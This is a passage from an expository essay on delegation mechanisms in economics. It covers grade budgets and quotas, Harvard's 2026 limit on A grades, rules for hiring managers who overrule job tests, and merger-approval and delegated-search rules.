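A budget also does better than a quota when she grades the students one at a time. With two students, it secures 25% of the possible gain instead of 18.75%, and with three it secures 38.9% instead of 30.5%.

### When she wants everyone near the middle

Budgets work poorly when the bias varies between students. Suppose the teacher dislikes singling anyone out, so her preferred grade is only a fifth as far from 1/2 as the student's performance is. For the same three students, she would like to give 0.46, 0.52 and 0.58. These add up to 1.56, so she takes 0.02 off each and gives 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56. The average is what the school asked for, but the grades hardly distinguish the best student from the worst. In a class of thirty, the budget would secure about 35% of the possible gain with this teacher, compared with 97% if her bias were constant.

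If grades must lie between 0 and 1, a teacher who loves contrasts could meet the budget by giving 1 to the top half of a large class and 0 to the bottom half. The school's expected loss would be 1/12 per student, the same as if everyone had received 1/2.

If the school thinks that the teacher may compress or stretch the grades as well as shift them, it should fix their variance along with their average. Frankel calls this a *two-moment mechanism*. Suppose her favourite grade is kθ + b, with k positive and both numbers unknown to the school. Her payoff from a grade a is then

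−(a − kθ − b)² = 2kaθ + 2ba − a² − (kθ + b)².

The school has fixed the sum of the grades and the sum of their squares, and the last term does not depend on the grades. So the teacher can only maximize the sum of aθ, which she does by giving higher grades for better work, in proportion to it. If the school requires an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, any teacher of this kind gives the three students about 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74.

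Each rule secures a different share of the possible gain when the students' performances are independent and uniform:

| Rule | What the school must know about the teacher | 2 students | 30 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | She shifts every grade by the same amount | 50% | 96.7% |
| Fixed average and variance | She may also compress or stretch the grades | 33% | about 96% |
| Ranking | She values higher grades at least as much for better work | 33% | 93.5% |

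A school that uses a ranking because it is unsure of the form of the bias gives up a third of what a budget would have gained with two students, but only about 3% with thirty. A budget can lose most of the gain if the bias takes another form, so a ranking looks like the safer choice for a large class.

These percentages fall if the students in a class tend to do well or badly together. If the correlation between any two performances is ρ, a budget achieves only (1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N of the possible gain. With thirty students and a correlation of 0.2, that is 77%, and an unlimited number of students would raise it only to 80%. The share falls because the teacher knows whether the class is good but can't use that knowledge under a budget.

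### When the quota does not fit the class

The idea of linking decisions instead of using payments is older than Frankel's paper. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein considered groups facing many copies of the same decision. They let each person report preferences freely, as long as the reports matched the expected frequencies overall. As the number of copies grows, this achieves any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off in expectation without making someone else worse off.

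Their result holds only in the limit, and the person who sets the quota has to know the true frequencies. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, worked out how large the errors are without these assumptions. For a single agent, the share of wrong decisions is at most

(number of types − 1) × (distance between the quota and the actual frequencies).

In the grading example, the types are the levels of performance. The distance is the smallest share of students whose level would have to change for the class to match the quota.

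The number of types matters because one mismatch can cause what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose the quota for thirty students is ten A's, ten B's and ten C's, but eleven deserve an A, ten a B and nine a C. The teacher has to give one of the A students a B, and may then have to give one of the B students a C. Two students then get the wrong grade, which is the most the formula allows with three types when the quota is off by one student. Ball and Kattwinkel proved that no other way of linking the decisions has a smaller general bound.

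Chance alone causes many errors in small classes. If each student independently has a one in five chance of deserving an A, and the school requires exactly one A for every five students, an average of 13% of students in a class of five will get the wrong grade. In a class of thirty, about 6% will. Ball and Kattwinkel's own example is a doctor whose regulator limits painkiller prescriptions to stop overprescribing. With 100 patients and a suitable quota, at most five will get the wrong treatment on average.

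Making more decisions does not correct a quota based on the wrong frequencies. If a regulator underestimates the need for the drug by one percentage point, Ball and Kattwinkel's bound on the share of patients treated wrongly is just under 2% for a doctor with many patients. They also proved that no sequence of linking rules can achieve the same standard for every distribution in a range, even as the number of decisions grows without limit. A school that wants an A to mean the same thing in every class therefore has to know how good each class is. A principal who knows nothing about the joint distribution of the states gains nothing from linking in the worst case.

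### What the school can safely ignore

Under all of Frankel's rules, the grades do not depend on the teacher's preferences. The school could have tried to learn about those preferences, for example by offering her a choice of grading schemes, as Tanner's director does. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, ask more generally when a principal should ignore whatever she cannot assign probabilities to.

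Their answer starts from the type of agent most tempted to misreport in each state, such as a particular set of exam results. Suppose that whenever these agents report honestly, all others do too. Then a principal who was certain to meet only these agents would choose the rule that ignores preferences, and no other rule can guarantee her more. Frankel's theorem is a special case of this result.

The same principle can also be a reason not to link decisions, depending on what the principal doesn't know. Zhang and Zhou consider a government that allocates both public housing and health care. It knows how needs are distributed among its citizens but not how individuals trade one benefit off against the other. They find that the government should run two separate programmes, because people's choices under a joint scheme would depend on those unknown trade-offs.

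A teacher with favourites causes the same problem. Frankel assumes that the teacher gives every student equal weight. In the example with performances of 0.3 and 0.6, suppose she still wants to add 0.5 to both grades, but cares three times as much about the weaker student. Her loss is then 0.841 if she ranks the two honestly and 0.641 if she reverses them, so she gives her favourite the higher grade. If the school knew her bias but not her favourites, a separate cap on each grade would be safer.

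Unequal weights are less of a problem if the school knows and shares them. If one of two students' grades counts double, Frankel's ranking rule uses three grades. If the double-weighted student ranks lower, he is equally likely to get the low or the middle grade, and the other student gets the high one. If he ranks higher, he is equally likely to get the middle or the high grade, and the other student gets the low one. If the school uses a budget instead, it only has to fix the weighted sum of the grades.

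The school can also use a looser budget if it knows that the teacher is generous and by how much. She and the school agree on how to distribute the grades for any given class average, so they disagree only about the average, and grading the whole class becomes a single delegation problem like Holmström's. Ball and Kattwinkel report that Frankel studied this Bayesian version in a 2016 paper and showed that, with normally distributed states, the principal should cap a weighted average of the agent's decisions. Unlike a fixed average, a cap lets the teacher give a bad class lower grades. But it would not stop a harsh teacher from marking everyone down, just as a spending ceiling would not stop an AI purchasing agent from spending too little.

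### Harvard's limit on A grades

Harvard's faculty voted in May 2026 to limit the number of A's in undergraduate courses. From fall 2027, an instructor may give A's to at most 20% of the students in a course plus four more. The vote was 458 to 201, and the university will reassess the policy after three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*. A's made up 20% of undergraduate grades in 2005, 40% in 2015 and 60% in 2025. Rinard (2026) writes in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s* that they rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year in philosophy courses.

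The limit is looser than any of Frankel's rules because it only caps the number of A's. Instructors may give as many A-minuses as they like. A generous instructor with thirty students can give ten A's and twenty A-minuses, which identifies the best third of the class but does not distinguish among the rest. Harvard does not need a minimum number of A's if it is confident that instructors tend to grade too generously, and the trend in grades supports that view.

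The four extra A's matter most in small courses. A class of five has no limit, and a class of ten can have six A's, or 60%, which was already the typical share in 2025. A class of 100 can have 24. If one student in five deserved an A and students' performances were independent, a class of thirty would have more deserving students than its limit of ten less than 3% of the time.

Selective courses are a harder case, because students do not enter them by chance. In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the editorial board of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, objects that the policy confuses a common grading standard with a common grading distribution. Its examples are Mathematics 55 and Physics 16, which students enter only with substantial preparation. If twenty of the thirty students in such a course did work that would earn an A elsewhere, ten of those twenty would have to receive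 a lower grade. This is the error that Ball and Kattwinkel measured, and a larger class would not reduce it.

A separate proposal at Harvard would have let such courses opt out of the limit by petition, but the faculty rejected it by 364 votes to 292, as Global News' *Harvard faculty approves cap on A grades for undergraduate students* reports. Frankel's proof suggests a reason to be cautious about exemptions, since the most generous instructors would ask for one however good their students were. But a university can look at a course's entry requirements and past results before it grants an exemption, while the school in Frankel's model has no such evidence.

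The faculty also voted, 498 to 157, to use students' average percentile rank instead of their grade point average when awarding internal honours. A percentile rank removes a constant bias without restricting the instructor, because adding the same amount to everyone's grade leaves the order unchanged. It cannot correct for instructors who give most of the class the same grade, or for differences in ability between classes. *What Does A Grade Mean?* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that when each course sets its own cutoffs, letter grades do not separate the difficulty of a course from the strictness of its grading.

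The instructors voted for the limit, which is unusual for a principal's restriction on its agents. The committee that proposed it called grade inflation a collective-action problem that "no one faculty member could fix." If the committee is right, much of the bias comes from pressure to match other instructors' grades, and measures other than a limit might reduce it. According to Fox News' *Harvard faculty vote to cap 'A' grades at 20%*, the rate of A's dropped by 7% after a university report on the problem in October 2025.

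Frankel's model takes the students' performance as given and requires the teacher to grade under whatever rule the school sets. At Harvard, instructors are already adapting because the dean of undergraduate education has urged them to follow the limit a year early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that some performance-based arts courses are replacing impressionistic grading with more concrete measures, and others are considering dropping letter grades. Rinard, who teaches a course on happiness, is planning a three-hour final and two written exams during class sections. She wants to keep the number of top marks within the limit while still giving an A-minus to everyone whose work is truly excellent.

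## Managers who select job applicants

A firm has to fill 100 jobs from 200 applicants. All of them have taken a test, and both the firm and its hiring manager see the scores. The manager also interviews the applicants and forms impressions that the firm cannot check. She learns things that the test misses, but she also likes some applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. The firm does not know how much those reasons influence her.

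The school in the grading case could not tell its students apart, so it could only limit the overall distribution of grades, but the firm can set a different limit for each test score. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2019, published in *Econometrica* in 2021) works out the best limits when the number of hires is fixed and the firm wants the highest average quality.

### An example with two scores

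Suppose 100 applicants score green and 100 score yellow. Applicants' quality averages 60 points among greens and 50 among yellows. In each group, half of the applicants are good, 15 points above the group's average, and half are poor, 15 points below it. A perceptive manager can tell the good applicants from the poor ones by interviewing them. She also likes half of the applicants, and is as likely to like a poor one as a good one.

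The firm might have any of three managers:

- A *fair* manager is perceptive. She adds 8 points to the applicants she likes and takes 8 off the others.
- A manager with *favourites* is just as perceptive, but she adds or takes off 25 points.
- An *uninformed* manager learns nothing from interviews, and adds or takes off 4 points.

Each manager hires the 100 applicants she rates highest, within whatever limit the firm sets. The average quality of the hires is then:

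| Manager | No limit | Greens only | Exactly 75 greens | At least 75 greens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| With favourites | 55 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Uninformed | 60 | 60 | 57.5 | 60 |

Without a limit, the fair manager and the one with favourites both hire 50 greens and 50 yellows, so the firm cannot distinguish them by the share of applicants they accept at each score. A manager who hires many yellows is relying on something besides the test, but that could be knowledge or favouritism.

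If the firm can later measure the quality of a manager's hires, it can tell how well informed and how biased she is. Frankel shows that, in his main model, the average test score and average quality of her past hires are enough to work out both. This works only if she chose freely and did not expect the firm to use her record to set future limits.

Requiring 75 greens improves the choices of the manager with favourites, because she has to replace poor yellows she likes, worth 35 points each, with good greens she doesn't like, worth 75 points each. The same limit makes the fair manager replace good yellows with poor greens. If the manager is one of these two and the firm is choosing between this limit and none, it should leave her free only if she is more than twice as likely to be fair as to have favourites.

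### The best acceptance rates

If the firm knows how informed and how biased its manager is, it can set an acceptance rate for each score and let her choose whom to accept. Frankel shows that the weakest applicant she accepts should have the same expected quality at every score. Otherwise the firm could gain by accepting one fewer applicant at one score and one more at another. This assumes that, among applicants with the same score, the ones she prefers are better on average.

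In Frankel's main model, applicants' quality, the errors in the test and in the manager's impressions, and her personal likings all follow normal distributions. Let η be the variance of her quality estimates among applicants with the same score, and σ² the variance of her likings. If she rates one of these applicants a point higher than another, the firm should expect a difference in quality of only

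η / (η + σ²).

In his numerical example, where the manager hires a third of the applicants, this is about 0.26. The acceptance rates implied by his formulas are:

| Test score | Manager left free | Best rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation below average | 20% | 1% |
| Average | 32% | 22% |
| One standard deviation above average | 47% | 76% |

In this example, applicants' quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average quality of hires is 0.488 if the firm uses only the test, 0.486 if it lets the manager choose freely, and 0.591 under the best rule. The best acceptance rates rise more steeply with the score when the manager is more biased or less well informed.

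The firm can get the same result by setting a minimum average test score for the people the manager hires. She may then hire someone with a low score if she also hires enough high scorers to meet the minimum, so an applicant with a low score has to impress her more. This rule resembles the fixed class average in the grading case, except that the manager cannot change the scores.

A minimum average also works well with few applicants. Frankel simulated a version that adjusts to the scores of the actual applicants. With 12 applicants for 4 jobs, it achieved 72% of the possible improvement over using the test alone, compared with 59% for the best set of separate quotas for different score ranges. With 96 applicants for 32 jobs, the minimum average achieved 96% and the quotas 85%.

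### When the firm does not know its manager

A manager may want to hire applicants with lower scores either because she has learned something about them or because she has favourites. The firm would like to give her more freedom in the first case and less in the second, but in both cases she would choose the lower average score if the firm let her.

Frankel found that if the firm knows how informed its manager is but not how biased, it should fix the average score rather than let her choose it. A more biased manager wants a lower average, but the firm wants hers to be higher, so she would use any flexibility to lower it. In the two-score example, both perceptive managers would take more yellows if they could, and the one with favourites would gain more from doing so.

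If the firm is unsure how informed the manager is, a *minimum* average can be better than a fixed one. A manager who knows her impressions are unreliable will rely more on the test, so the uninformed manager does better with at least 75 greens than with exactly 75. When both her information and her bias are unknown, Frankel found that a minimum average is optimal under a condition on how the possible managers are distributed, though the minimum may still constrain all of them.

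The firm needs to know less if the manager's only fault is that she gives the wrong weight to what she learns. Suppose the test measures technical skill, the interview reveals social skills, and she cares too much or too little about social skills. Among applicants with the same test score, she still ranks people as the firm would. If the firm sets the right acceptance rate for each score, she hires exactly the people it wants, and those rates don't depend on the size or direction of her bias. But a minimum average score for hires would not restrain a manager who cares too little about social skills, because she already hires too many high scorers.

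The firm can also hide the test scores from the manager. She reports her impression of every applicant, and the firm checks whether her reports vary and correlate with the scores as much as honest reports would. If they don't, it hires at random. In the normal model, Frankel shows that this threat makes her report honestly, so the firm can combine her impressions with the scores and ignore her likings. But the firm has to know in advance how accurate her impressions are.

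### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The longer stay matters because the median worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

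They then measured how often managers overruled the test. They counted an *exception* for every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant and passed over the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. In the two-score example, a manager who hires 50 yellows and passes over 50 greens makes 2,500 exceptions out of a possible 10,000, a rate of 25%. The average rate at the 15 firms was 22%.

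Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

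They also compared people hired as exceptions with people whom the same managers passed over and hired later. The greens hired later stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and the 4% difference could be due to chance.

The data cannot be used to tell whether a manager is biased or mistaken. In the model, a manager who favours people like herself behaves the same way as one who overestimates her ability to judge candidates, because both respond to something unrelated to quality. The difference matters because feedback on past hires might correct a mistake but not a preference.

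Some exceptions may not have been the managers' choice. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined would count as an exception. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the hires, showed no sign of this trade-off, although the estimates were imprecise.

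None of this shows that firms should ban exceptions. In the two-score example, the fair manager and the one with favourites make exceptions equally often, and a ban would lose 10 points with the fair manager and gain only 5 with the other. The results also may not apply to skilled jobs, where an interviewer's judgement could be worth more.

### Rewarding good choices with more freedom

If the bias is known and vacancies arise one at a time, the principal can make the agent's future freedom depend on its choices. In *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) studied a labour market authority (the principal) that regulates a firm (the agent) biased against a demographic group. In each period, the firm can hire one applicant from this group, whose quality x only the firm can see. A hire is worth x to the authority and x − η to the firm, where η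 is the firm's bias. Not hiring is worth 0 to both.

A firm left free to choose rejects every applicant whose quality is below η. Ordering it to hire everyone gains the authority nothing, because the average quality is 0. Martellini and Menzio found that when the bias is large enough, the best rule gives the firm more freedom after each hire and less after each rejection. After enough rejections, the authority may take over and hire every later applicant from the group. This is certain to happen eventually, even though the authority gains nothing from it, because the threat has to be real.

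A simplified version shows how the threat of a takeover works. Suppose quality is uniform between −1 and 1, the bias is 0.6, and each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A free firm hires only applicants above 0.6, which is worth 0.16 per period to the authority. Now suppose that rejecting today's applicant carries a 7% risk of a permanent takeover and that, if there is no takeover, the firm is free from tomorrow on. The firm then lowers today's standard to about 0.2. This raises the authority's value from today's decision from 0.16 to 0.24, while the risk of a takeover lowers its expected future value by about 0.06.

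*The Dean and The Chair* (Martellini and Menzio, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a quota on the share of applicants hired each year is not optimal here. A quota can force the firm to hire weak applicants after a run of bad luck. Under the paper's rule, the firm can still reject a very weak applicant and accept the penalty. The rule's advantage over quotas depends on impatience, since quotas become optimal as the parties become infinitely patient.

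The authority has to know the firm's bias to set the right penalty. With the same 7% risk, an unbiased firm would start hiring applicants with quality as low as −0.16, although both the firm and the authority would be better off without them.

### A floor for officials who screen applicants

Some agents choose what applicants must do to qualify. A government may let local officials decide how much support people get unconditionally and how much more they get for doing menial work. The work requirement helps identify those who need the money most, but it also burdens them. In *Delegated Costly Screening*, Malladi (2021) asked how a policymaker should limit such an official's choices when both judge a scheme by its worst case.

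He found that the policymaker should set a floor at the smallest award she would give if she designed the scheme herself. Such a floor is never worse for her than leaving the official free to choose, however their aims differ, and it can be better.

When they disagree only about how to weigh mistaken awards against the burden on applicants, the value of the floor depends on the direction of the disagreement. A calculation based on Malladi's two-type example shows why. Suppose one applicant should ideally get nothing and the other $400 a week, but only the applicants know which is which. These are the schemes that a policymaker who weighs the two aims equally and two possible officials would choose:

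| Who designs the scheme | Weight on mistaken awards | Award without work | Award with work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policymaker | 50% | $183 | $300 |
| Official more concerned about mistakes | 80% | $116 | $375 |
| Official more concerned about the burden | 20% | $200 | No work option |

With a floor of $183, the official who worries more about mistakes has to raise the lower award. His worst case is then the applicant who should get nothing but receives $183, and changing the higher award cannot improve that. He therefore has no reason to depart from the policymaker's scheme, though he may like other schemes equally well. Malladi assumes that in such a tie he picks the scheme the policymaker prefers. To set this floor, the policymaker needs to know only the direction of his bias.

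The floor has no effect on the official who worries more about the burden, because he already gives everyone $200. Malladi proved that no range of permitted awards improves on leaving such an official free. A gap around $200 might push him towards either a lower or a higher basic award. Any rule that helps with one official of this kind makes things worse with another who weighs the burden differently.

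## Firms that propose mergers and projects for approval

A firm that wants to merge with a rival has to ask a competition authority for approval. The authority can estimate how the proposed merger would affect the firm's profits and consumers, but it cannot see which other mergers the firm could have proposed instead.

In the earlier cases, the principal knew which actions were possible but not how the agent ranked them. Here, the authority can verify what a proposed merger is worth to both sides, but it does not know which other mergers the firm could have proposed. Headquarters has the same problem when a division proposes an investment, and so does a university when a department proposes someone to hire.

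In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) studied a principal who has a prior over the available projects and decides which to permit.

### Why an authority should block some good mergers

Economists disagree about whether an authority should approve every merger that raises total welfare (profits plus benefits to consumers) or only those that do not harm consumers. The second standard can be better even for an authority that cares only about total welfare.

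Suppose a merger with a large rival would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4. The firm may also be able to merge with a small rival, which would raise profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 4. Under a total welfare standard, the firm proposes the large merger, for a total gain of 6. Under a consumer standard, it proposes the small one, for a total gain of 9. But if the small merger is impossible, the consumer standard blocks the large one and the gain is zero. The consumer standard therefore gives a higher average gain only if the probability that the small merger is possible is above two-thirds.

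Armstrong and Vickers found that the authority should set a minimum consumer benefit for each level of profit, a rule that usually differs from both of these standards. At the right minimum, the authority gains as much from a merger that barely meets the requirement as it would expect to gain from the firm's next choice, which may be no merger at all.

If the firm sometimes has more than one possible merger, this rule blocks some that would raise total welfare. Blocking a merger that would barely raise welfare sacrifices very little, and the firm may then propose one that raises it much more. Blocking helps more when a merger is very profitable, because the firm would choose it over more of the alternatives. So the more profitable a merger is, the more it must raise welfare to be approved.

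In an example from the working paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), the profit gain is uniform between 0 and 1, the consumer gain is uniform between −1 and 1, and the two are independent. The number of possible mergers follows a Poisson distribution. For an authority that cares about total welfare, their formula gives these minimum consumer gains:

| Average number of possible mergers | If profits rise by 0.5 | If profits rise by 1 |
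| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.19 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

If the firm almost never has more than one possible merger to choose from, the authority should approve any merger that raises total welfare. If the firm has four possible mergers on average, the authority should apply exactly the consumer standard, and if it has ten, a stricter one. The authority needs to estimate the average number of possible mergers to know which rule to use.

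Nocke and Whinston (2013) studied mergers that differ in ways known in advance, such as the partner's size, and accounted for bargaining between the firms. According to *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2022), they found that the authority should set a tougher standard for mergers with larger partners.

### One proposal and no prior

Guo and Shmaya assume that the authority has no prior over the menu. It may never have dealt with a similar market, or its past cases may be a poor guide to this one. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret across all finite menus of projects, measuring regret against the best project available.

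Let v be a project's value to the authority, between 0 and 1, and u its value to the firm, between a known minimum u₀ and 1. If the authority rejects everything, both get 0, so no project in this model is harmful.

If the authority must either accept or reject each project for certain, it cannot guarantee a regret below 1/2. Suppose the firm proposes a project worth 1 to itself and 1/2 to the authority. The authority could have a regret of 1/2 if it accepts, because the firm may be hiding a project worth 1 to the authority, or if it rejects, because the firm may have had no other project.

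Accepting some projects with a probability between 0 and 1 reduces the worst-case regret. If the firm can propose only one project, Guo and Shmaya's best rule is:

- Accept the project for certain if v is at least 1/(2 − u₀).
- Otherwise, accept it with probability u₀/u.

The probability of approval falls as the project becomes more valuable to the firm, by just enough that a firm proposing any project below the threshold expects exactly u₀. The firm could get at least that much from any project above the threshold, so it has no reason to hide one and propose a project below the threshold instead. If all its projects are below the threshold, it is indifferent between them, and Guo and Shmaya assume that it proposes the one the authority likes best.

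The threshold t balances two kinds of regret. If a firm has several projects above t, it proposes its own favourite, and the authority loses at most 1 − t. If a firm has only projects below t, the authority may reject its proposal and lose at most (1 − u₀)t. The two maximum losses are equal when t = 1/(2 − u₀).

No other rule for single proposals has a lower worst-case regret. Suppose a project is worth 1 to the firm and t to the authority. If the authority accepts it with a probability above u₀, a firm that also has a project worth u₀ to itself and 1 to the authority will propose the first and hide the second, so the regret is at least 1 − t. If the probability is u₀ or less and the firm has no other project, the regret is at least (1 − u₀)t.

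Suppose u₀ = 0.5, so the threshold is 2/3. A large merger is worth 1 to the firm and 0.6 to the authority, and a small one is worth 0.6 to the firm and 0.9 to the authority. The authority accepts the large merger half the time, which gives the firm an expected 0.5. It always accepts the small one, which gives the firm 0.6, so the firm proposes the small merger if it can. If the authority accepted the large merger 70% of the time, the firm would propose it and hide the small one.

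### Why several proposals do better

When a firm may propose only one project, the authority has to reject some projects it would like to accept, to discourage the firm from hiding better ones. Even when the large merger is the only one possible, the authority rejects it half the time. If the firm may propose several projects, the authority can reward it for disclosing a better one and doesn't have to reject lone proposals as often.

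Guo and Shmaya's rule guarantees a firm that proposes several projects at least as much as it could have expected from proposing any one of them alone. The authority then chooses a project using the lottery that is best for itself among those that meet this guarantee. The firm therefore never loses by proposing another project.

With u₀ = 0.5, this rule has a worst-case regret of about 0.172. That figure determines how often the authority can accept the large merger when the firm proposes nothing else. Suppose the firm also had a project worth 0.5 to itself and 1 to the authority. If the authority chose the large merger over that project with probability q, its regret would be 0.4q, so q can be at most 0.429. At q = 0.429, the firm's expected payoff would be 0.429 × 1 + 0.571 × 0.5 = 0.714. The authority can therefore accept the large merger alone with probability 0.714 without giving the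 firm a reason to hide the better project.

If the firm proposes both the large and the small merger, the authority chooses the large one with probability 0.286 and the small one otherwise. This again gives the firm 0.714. The authority's expected payoffs are:

| What is possible | Accept if v is at least 1/2 | Best rule for one proposal | Best rule for several proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
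| Only the large merger | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Only the small merger | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Largest possible regret over all menus | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Allowing several proposals halves the worst-case regret, but when both mergers are possible, the authority does better with the one-proposal rule because the firm gets less. An authority that was fairly sure the small merger was possible would have reason to prefer that rule.

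Two proposals are enough to achieve the lowest worst-case regret. The firm proposes the project it would have chosen if it could propose only one, along with the project the authority likes best.

All of this requires the authority to keep its word. If it always picks the best proposed project, the firm will propose only its own favourite. Guo and Shmaya show that several proposals have no advantage over one if the authority can commit to rejecting every proposal but not to choosing a worse project over a better one.

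Armstrong and Vickers found it hard to imagine a principal committing to a lottery. Guo and Shmaya reply that organisations can vary the chances of approval through their procedures. They cite a 1986 survey of manufacturers by Ross, in which an employee had ideas for cutting energy costs but could advocate only one. Projects above $1 million needed enthusiastic support from several levels of management, which was hard to get for mere cost-cutting, so he proposed a smaller project. The example is consistent with the incentives the rule creates, but it does not show that the company chose at random.

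In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2024) also encourages disclosure by promising that it will not harm the expert. The principal commits to a plan and can replace it only if the expert agrees, so the expert can reveal new options without risk. The process continues until the expert has nothing more to reveal or rejects a proposal. Piermont found that a principal who cares about the worst case should choose the best acceptable plan at each round, as if the expert had nothing left to reveal.

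### One threshold that secures half the best value

Guo and Shmaya's authority uses the firm's payoff to set the acceptance probability. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, found a guarantee for a principal who knows nothing about the agent's preferences among the projects. She must know how her own values are distributed and be able to verify the value of the project she is offered. If the projects' values are independent, she can accept any project whose value is above a single threshold and expect at least half of what she would get by choosing the best project herself.

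The proof uses a *prophet inequality*, a result about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. A gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold can expect at least half as much as a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance. Similarly, an agent facing a threshold goes down its own list of favourites and proposes the first project that the principal will accept. The principal doesn't know the order of the list, but the gambler's guarantee holds for any order.

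Let x₁, …, xₙ be the projects' values to the principal, none of them negative, and let M be the largest. She sets the threshold θ at the median of M, so that with probability 1/2 at least one project is eligible. (If some exact values have positive probability, the right rule may be to accept only projects worth strictly more than θ.)

Whenever a project is eligible, she gets at least θ. If project i is the only eligible one, the agent has to propose it, and she also gets the excess xᵢ − θ. The other projects all fall below θ with probability at least 1/2, and because the values are independent, this is true whatever project i is worth. Therefore

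her expected payoff ≥ θ/2 + ½ Σ E[max(xᵢ − θ, 0)].

The best value cannot exceed θ by more than the sum of all the excesses, so

E[M] ≤ θ + Σ E[max(xᵢ − θ, 0)].

The right-hand side of the first inequality is half that of the second, which proves the guarantee.

Suppose there are two projects with values uniform between 0 and 1. The better one is worth 2/3 on average. The median of the better value is √(1/2), or about 0.707. The principal's expected payoff depends on the threshold and on how the agent chooses when both projects are eligible:

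| Threshold | Agent always picks the worse eligible project | Agent's preference is unrelated to her values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.333 (50% of 2/3) | 0.500 (75%) |
| 0.414 | 0.552 (83%) | 0.586 (88%) |
| 0.707 | 0.423 (63%) | 0.427 (64%) |

The median threshold's guarantee holds even when the agent always picks the worse project, but the threshold is too strict here because it leaves the principal with nothing half the time. The best threshold against such an agent is 0.414. The median is convenient because it works for every distribution, but a principal who knows the distribution should calculate her own threshold.

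In general, the principal cannot be sure of getting more than half the average value of the best available project. Suppose one project is always worth 1, and another is worth 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise worth nothing. The best available project is worth 1.99 on average. If the agent prefers the safe project, the principal gets 1 on average whether she permits it or forbids it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the limit is the same when all the projects are drawn from one distribution.

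### What the guarantee depends on

The agent must prefer proposing something to proposing nothing. Kleinberg and Kleinberg ensure this by assuming that no project is worth less to the agent than the status quo. If a firm prefers the status quo to every merger above the threshold, it proposes nothing, and the authority gets nothing. The agent must also look at all the projects, and the principal must refuse every project below the threshold even when she would like to accept it.

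Independence is important too. Suppose a market may be small, medium or large, with probabilities in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1. The best project is worth 1, 10 or 100 respectively, and the firm's favourite is always worth a tenth as much. A threshold of 1 excludes the favourite only in a small market and secures 40% of the best expected value, which is the most any threshold can secure. With ten market sizes following the same pattern, the best threshold secures only 19%.

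More information allows a better guarantee. If all the projects come from the same continuous distribution and the agent's payoffs are independent of the principal's, Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a threshold guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the principal can also see what the project is worth to the agent, she can require a higher payoff for herself from projects the agent values more, as in Armstrong and Vickers's rule. The guarantee then approaches 74.5% as the number of projects grows.

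The principal needs a different threshold when searching is costly. In another of Kleinberg and Kleinberg's models, both parties know the possible projects and their values, but the agent must pay to check whether each is feasible. The principal counts those costs as a loss to herself. She should divide the cost of checking a project by the probability that it is feasible, then subtract the result from the project's value. A threshold on this adjusted value again guarantees her half of what she could get, after costs, by searching herself. Armstrong and Vickers found that the principal may even permit some projects that harm her, because a better chance of approval encourages the agent to search.

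In *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) extended the method to a large class of search problems and showed that the principal can still get a constant fraction of the best value. In a simple version of their problem, random rules did better than deterministic ones in some instances but not in the worst case.

### Thresholds on the bias instead of the value

Sometimes the principal cannot verify what the chosen option is worth, even afterwards. For example, a company may rely on a machine operator to say which equipment suits the job. The company knows what each machine costs and that the operator ignores the cost. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2022) studied such problems in *Simple Delegated Choice*. In their model, the agent values each option at its value to the principal plus a fixed bias for that option, and the principal knows the bias but not the value.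 She can permit only the options with a bias below some threshold. In the equipment example, the bias is the machine's cost, so the threshold is a budget.

The example comes from Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Delegation*. There are three equally likely jobs, and the company's payoff is the machine's value minus its price:

| Machine | Price | Value for job 1 | Value for job 2 | Value for job 3 |
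| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

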